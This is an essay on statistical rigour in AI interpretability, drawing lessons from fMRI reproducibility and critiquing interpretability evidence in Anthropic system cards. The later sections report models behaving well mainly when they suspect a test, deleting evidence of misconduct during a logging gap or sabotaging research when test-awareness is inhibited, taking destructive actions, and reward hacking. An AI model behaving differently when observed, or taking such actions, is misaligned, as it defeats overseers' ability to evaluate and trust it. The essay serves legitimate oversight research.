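Researchers now share more of their data. Many put their scans on OpenNeuro, a public archive, in a standard format that other groups' software can read. Some publish the full statistical map, with a value for every voxel, instead of only the patches that passed a threshold. All the main software packages offer permutation tests. Public datasets with thousands of people have made larger studies possible.

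Another reform, preregistration, came mainly from psychology, which had its own replication crisis. Researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Both practices make it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report only the best one.

Some evidence suggests that these changes helped. Uncorrected results seem to be less common than in 2008. Data sharing has the clearest benefit, because Eklund and colleagues needed public scans to run their test of cluster statistics. It is much harder to show that published findings have become more accurate, because the reforms arrived gradually and overlapped, and no part of the field went without them for comparison.

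### Seventy teams and one dataset

In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the best-known test of how much an fMRI result depends on the analyst. They gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles that could win or lose money. Teams could use either the raw scans or a cleaned version. Each team tested nine hypotheses, answering yes or no to whether activity in a given brain region was significantly related to a given feature of the task. According to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, which describes a dataset for studying how results vary with the analysis, no two teams used the same sequence of processing steps.

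The teams disagreed substantially about most of the hypotheses, and their thresholded maps overlapped little. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the study also found that many of the maps were strongly correlated before thresholding. They complain that researchers usually cite the study only for the disagreement.

Both results can be true because a threshold can turn small differences into opposite answers. Suppose a region needs a test statistic of 3.1 to count as active, and the teams' values are spread evenly between 2.8 and 3.4. Half the teams will report activity and half won't, although their estimates are nearly the same. This doesn't explain all the disagreement, because a large group of teams, but not all of them, produced similar maps.

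The teams' disagreement also shows a limit of preregistration. Their hypotheses were fixed in advance, but researchers who specify a hypothesis and not the analysis still have a lot of freedom in how they test it. Mahale reports thousands of circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, which suggests that interpretability researchers have at least as much freedom.

Publishing the full maps also meant that *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* could reuse those from 55 of the teams to study how to combine results from different analyses of the same data. An interpretability paper could similarly publish the score of every head or feature it searched, so readers could apply their own threshold and see how close the runners-up came.

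Other researchers have since set up similar projects for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* describes two of them, EEGManyPipelines and EEGManyLabs.

### Five steps for reporting a claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a set of reporting practices for interpretability, which amount to five steps:

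1. State the behaviour the claim is about, the inputs it covers, the kinds of explanation considered and the measure of error.
2. Report how well the chosen explanation fits, and how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and analysis settings.
3. Compare the result with null networks or other controls that suit the claim.
4. Say which rival explanations remain. If several fit equally well, report all of them as a group instead of picking one.
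5. Limit the wording to what the study tested, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

Uncertainty is harder to report for a circuit than for a number, but a researcher can repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how often each component appears. If one attention head appears in 98 of 100 circuits and another in 40, readers have more reason to rely on the first head's part in the explanation.

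Researchers don't need to use the paper's formal notation, as long as they can say what they are explaining and how they measured success. Reporting these choices also helps readers judge the result. For example, readers who know that a circuit was one of only three candidates won't mistake it for the best possible circuit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these tests need not take much compute, even for large models. Most methods don't require retraining the model. Several controls, such as shuffling labels or randomising one block of layers, need at most a single pass through the network. Resampling can reuse saved activations, and 20 null networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

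This estimate is fair for probes but too optimistic for sparse autoencoders, which may need days of retraining. It also leaves out the researchers' time. Writing prompts that separate two plausible explanations can take much longer than running them.

### Does this feature detect deception?

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a chat model and finds a feature whose strongest examples all involve lying. The draft paper says that the feature "detects deception". (The numbers in this example are invented.)

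"Deception" could mean a story about a liar, a lie told by the user, or a false statement by the model. The researcher chooses the last and writes conversations in which the model plays someone selling a used car. The prompt tells the model about a fault in the car, and the buyer asks whether it has any. An answer counts as deceptive if it denies the fault. The claim is now about false denials in role-played car sales, a much narrower category than deception in general.

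The researcher chose the feature using other conversations, so the search does not inflate its score on 400 new ones. Half of the new conversations are deceptive, and the feature classifies 78% of the 400 correctly. If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 74–82%. But they come from 20 scenarios with 20 conversations each, and conversations from the same scenario, such as those about the same car, resemble one another. If the correlation between results from the same scenario is 0.2, the variance of the score is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the interval widens to about 69–87%.

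That accuracy also depends on half the answers being deceptive. Suppose only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in ordinary use, and the feature is still right 78% of the time for both kinds of answer. Among a million answers, it would flag 780 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 219,780 honest ones, so only about one flagged answer in 283 would be deceptive.

Next, the researcher makes 20 copies of the model with random weights, trains an autoencoder on each and selects the best feature in the same way. These 20 features score between 64% and 71% on the new conversations. The real feature scores higher than all of them, so *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is reasonable evidence that training made a difference. However, it scores only seven percentage points higher than the best feature from a random network. That feature could be responding to words that are more common in false answers.

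The researcher still has to rule out other explanations. The feature might respond to any denial, so the researcher adds conversations in which the car has no fault and the model truthfully says so. It might also respond to deception as a topic, so the researcher asks the model for accurate summaries of news stories about fraud. Suppose the feature is mostly inactive for the honest denials but strongly active for the summaries. Then it probably doesn't respond to denials in general, but it may still respond to deception as a topic, and the researcher has to report that possibility in the paper.

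Finally, the researcher switches the feature off, and the number of conversations in which the model denies the fault falls from 60 in 100 to 35. Switching off 20 random features one at a time, each matched for usual strength, leaves between 52 and 63 denials. The model's answers also remain coherent, so the drop is probably not due to general damage.

Each piece of evidence supports a different wording:

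| Permitted wording | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active when the model falsely denies a fault | Activations on the stated conversations, including counterexamples | Whether this holds in new conversations |
| It carries information about whether a denial is false | Accurate predictions in new scenarios | Whether the model learned this information or uses it |
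| Training made it more informative | A better score than the best features from null networks | Whether the model uses it |
| It causes some of the false denials in these conversations | Fewer false denials when it is switched off, compared with matched random features | How it causes them, and whether it does so elsewhere |

Even the result in the last row doesn't justify saying that the feature "detects deception", which would repeat the mistake of calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor". If the model used this feature to detect and prevent its own lies, switching it off should have made lying more common. The result instead suggests that the feature helps produce false denials, perhaps by making deception more prominent as a topic.

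### Interpretability in safety assessments

AI developers already use this kind of evidence to assess new models. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes what the company believed was the first examination of a leading language model's internals before release.

The examination addressed a problem with Anthropic's behavioural tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely misbehave when they say this. Good results might therefore overstate how well the model would behave in real use.

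Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for features that had become more active over the later stages of training. Several of the features that increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct were related to fake or fictional content. The researchers then collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Four were features from this comparison, and six were features found by less systematic methods. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

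The researchers inhibited each of the 14 directions in turn by pushing the activations the opposite way, and ran the model on 100 artificial scenarios. In one, the model could delete evidence of misconduct during a gap in the system's logging. Without inhibition, the model said it was being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the directions made such statements less common. Inhibiting some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most of the rates were zero or between 1% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

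The most important control was a set of ten random features, scaled to the same size as the chosen features. Inhibiting the random features reduced statements about testing by less and led to no misconduct, so the strength of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. Anthropic also tried inhibition in other scenarios. It led to misconduct in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to inhibition than the final one.

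Anthropic also checked whether the four features from the training comparison predicted behaviour when nobody intervened on the model. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version, the features distinguished misconduct from good behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. This check matters because an intervention can show that a feature is able to change behaviour without showing that it normally does.

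The study has several statistical weaknesses. The researchers informally adjusted the inhibition strength to get the largest effects possible without making the output incoherent. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the effect of that direction. Even without this bias, a rate of 8 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 4–15%, which is too wide to show that the true rate is below Claude Sonnet 4's.

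Ten random features are also too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, since even a direction that has a larger effect than all ten gets a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. Several of the chosen directions had an effect, so the evidence as a whole is stronger than a single p-value of 0.09. But the random features are not a matched control for the four directions derived from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't scale those directions to the same size as the features.

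The card reports no comparison with a null network. This omission would be serious if the claim were that the features are meaningful because they have convincing labels. It matters less for the effect of inhibiting them, which the random features test more directly. Anthropic also used the artificial scenarios both to choose some features and to test them. This is milder than the error Vul and colleagues criticised, because Anthropic chose those features for having become more active, not because inhibiting them led to misconduct.

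A bigger uncertainty is what the directions represent. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" makes the model more likely to produce words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", and many of the scenarios involve tampering with records. Inhibiting the feature might therefore make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than less aware that it is being tested. Anthropic considered the related possibility that its directions mixed awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, and thought this less likely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. This is a good argument for the pairs, but it is weaker for this feature. One way to test what the feature represents would be to inhibit it while the model checks ordinary invoices for fraud.

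The evidence supports the claim that inhibiting some directions related to fiction and testing made misconduct more common in one set of artificial scenarios. Anthropic went slightly further, concluding that the model's good behaviour was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". That conclusion may well be right, and Anthropic included many of the same caveats.

Anthropic found that none of the features that changed during training seemed related to deception or secrecy, but it described these experiments in the card as "far from airtight". Comparing two stages of training would miss a deception feature that was equally active in both, just as a blank voxel on a brain map doesn't show that the region was inactive.

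### Later system cards

Anthropic now regularly uses interpretability in its assessments. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the methods Anthropic tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that Anthropic monitored the model's training with features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

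According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on that card, the system flagged transcripts where a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. This is a sensible way to choose what to read, and it turned up cases of manipulation and rule-breaking. But if the percentile comes from the same transcripts, about 1% will be flagged whatever the feature represents, so the number of flags is not evidence of deception. Researchers could show that the feature helps by comparing how often real problems appear in flagged transcripts and in randomly chosen ones.

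The same notes describe a tool that writes a summary of the activations at each token. The summaries may contain fabrications, but the notes treat repeated mentions of a concept at different positions as solid evidence. Such repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearby positions share much of their context. An error at one position is therefore likely to recur at the next, much as noise in one voxel resembles noise in its neighbours.

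Some wording in these cards is also stronger than evidence from activations usually supports. The summary of the Claude Mythos 5 card states that the model sometimes takes destructive actions, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". A probe or feature could show that activations carry information about whether an action breaks a rule. Saying that the model is aware of this while acting also implies that it uses the information, and testing that would require an intervention.

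*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out a similar problem with a score in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness in the model's activations are connected to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

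The score's definition is causal because it requires that awareness "shape a substantive choice". But cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The investigator could be matching a vague signal to a choice the model would have made anyway. To measure how often this happens, Anthropic could give the investigator activations from a different transcript and count how many pairs still score 6 or more. If 30% did, the 43% would mean much less than if 2% did.

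Anthropic is likely to rely more on such evidence. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it.

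Lindsey notes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The five steps are hard to apply to these cases because an investigator usually starts with a single event and then looks for an explanation. A good check is to state what the explanation predicts about similar situations, then run the model on them.

### Objections to statistical reform

Some researchers expect better methods to solve most of these problems. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the image classifier InceptionV1 looked incoherent mainly because of design flaws and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If researchers can study neurons directly, they may not need sparse autoencoders and can avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce.

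Better methods would help, since statistics can't fix a tool that measures the wrong thing, but researchers need controls to tell whether a method is better. Random directions in BERT, which are mixtures of its neurons, looked as meaningful as the individual neurons. A high percentage of interpretable neurons is therefore most informative when reported with the percentage for random directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many recent improvements, such as limits on a probe's complexity and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies.

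Another objection is that strict standards would slow early research. A researcher with a new idea may not know what to measure yet, let alone which null network to use. The interpretability team at Anthropic handles this by publishing informal updates. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved way to read concepts from a model's layers. The team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

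This arrangement is good as long as the label stays with the result. A preliminary finding can be useful to other researchers and still be too weak to support a decision to release a model. The controls a claim needs should depend on what people will do with it, so a finding from an informal update should go through the five steps before anyone uses it in a safety assessment.

The most serious objection is that an interpretability tool only needs to be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on testable tasks. If a tool catches misconduct that other tools miss, it may not matter whether its explanation of the network is unique or even correct.

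Testing a feature on a practical task avoids some of the problems with interpretability claims, because success on the task is easier to check than the meaning of the feature. But the result also needs to be compared with that of a simpler method. Suppose a feature detects 30 of 40 planted lies. If a search for suspicious words detects 29, the feature has added almost nothing. The team would also need to choose the feature using different lies from the ones they test it on.

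A practical task can also be a poor stand-in for the real goal. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable response to the DeepMind team, asks how researchers would notice if success on the task stopped reflecting progress on safety. An explanation of why the tool works could help by suggesting when the tool might fail.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 study shows how easily a retelling can overstate a useful result. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, calls the study an influential example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new approach. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes the study as subtracting an "eval-awareness" vector to turn a "suspicious 0%" rate of misalignment into "a more believable 8%". But 8% was close to the highest rate for any of the 14 directions, and the experiment gives no reason to think that 8% is closer than 0% to the rate in real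 use. Readers who knew about the other 13 directions would be less likely to take 8% as a corrected rate.

### How many findings are wrong?

A test on random networks can show that an interpretability method sometimes produces convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain. It doesn't show how many published findings depend on that method, or how many of those are false. Critics who infer either number from such a test can make the same mistake as Eklund and colleagues, who said their results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies.

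*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes close to this mistake. It says its literature review indicates that the most common interpretability tasks have no unique answer. But the review collects reported failures, so it can't show how common failure is. The paper also concludes that non-identifiability is a root cause shared by the failures, although it attributes its own example, the untrained copy of BERT, to a missing correction and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed.

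A better estimate of the share of published claims that lack good support would start with a random sample of claims about models that anyone can download. Researchers would rerun each analysis on new inputs and with a suitable control, chosen before they saw the results. If 30 of 100 claims failed, the 95% confidence interval for the whole literature would be about 22–40%. Some of the claims that failed would still be true.
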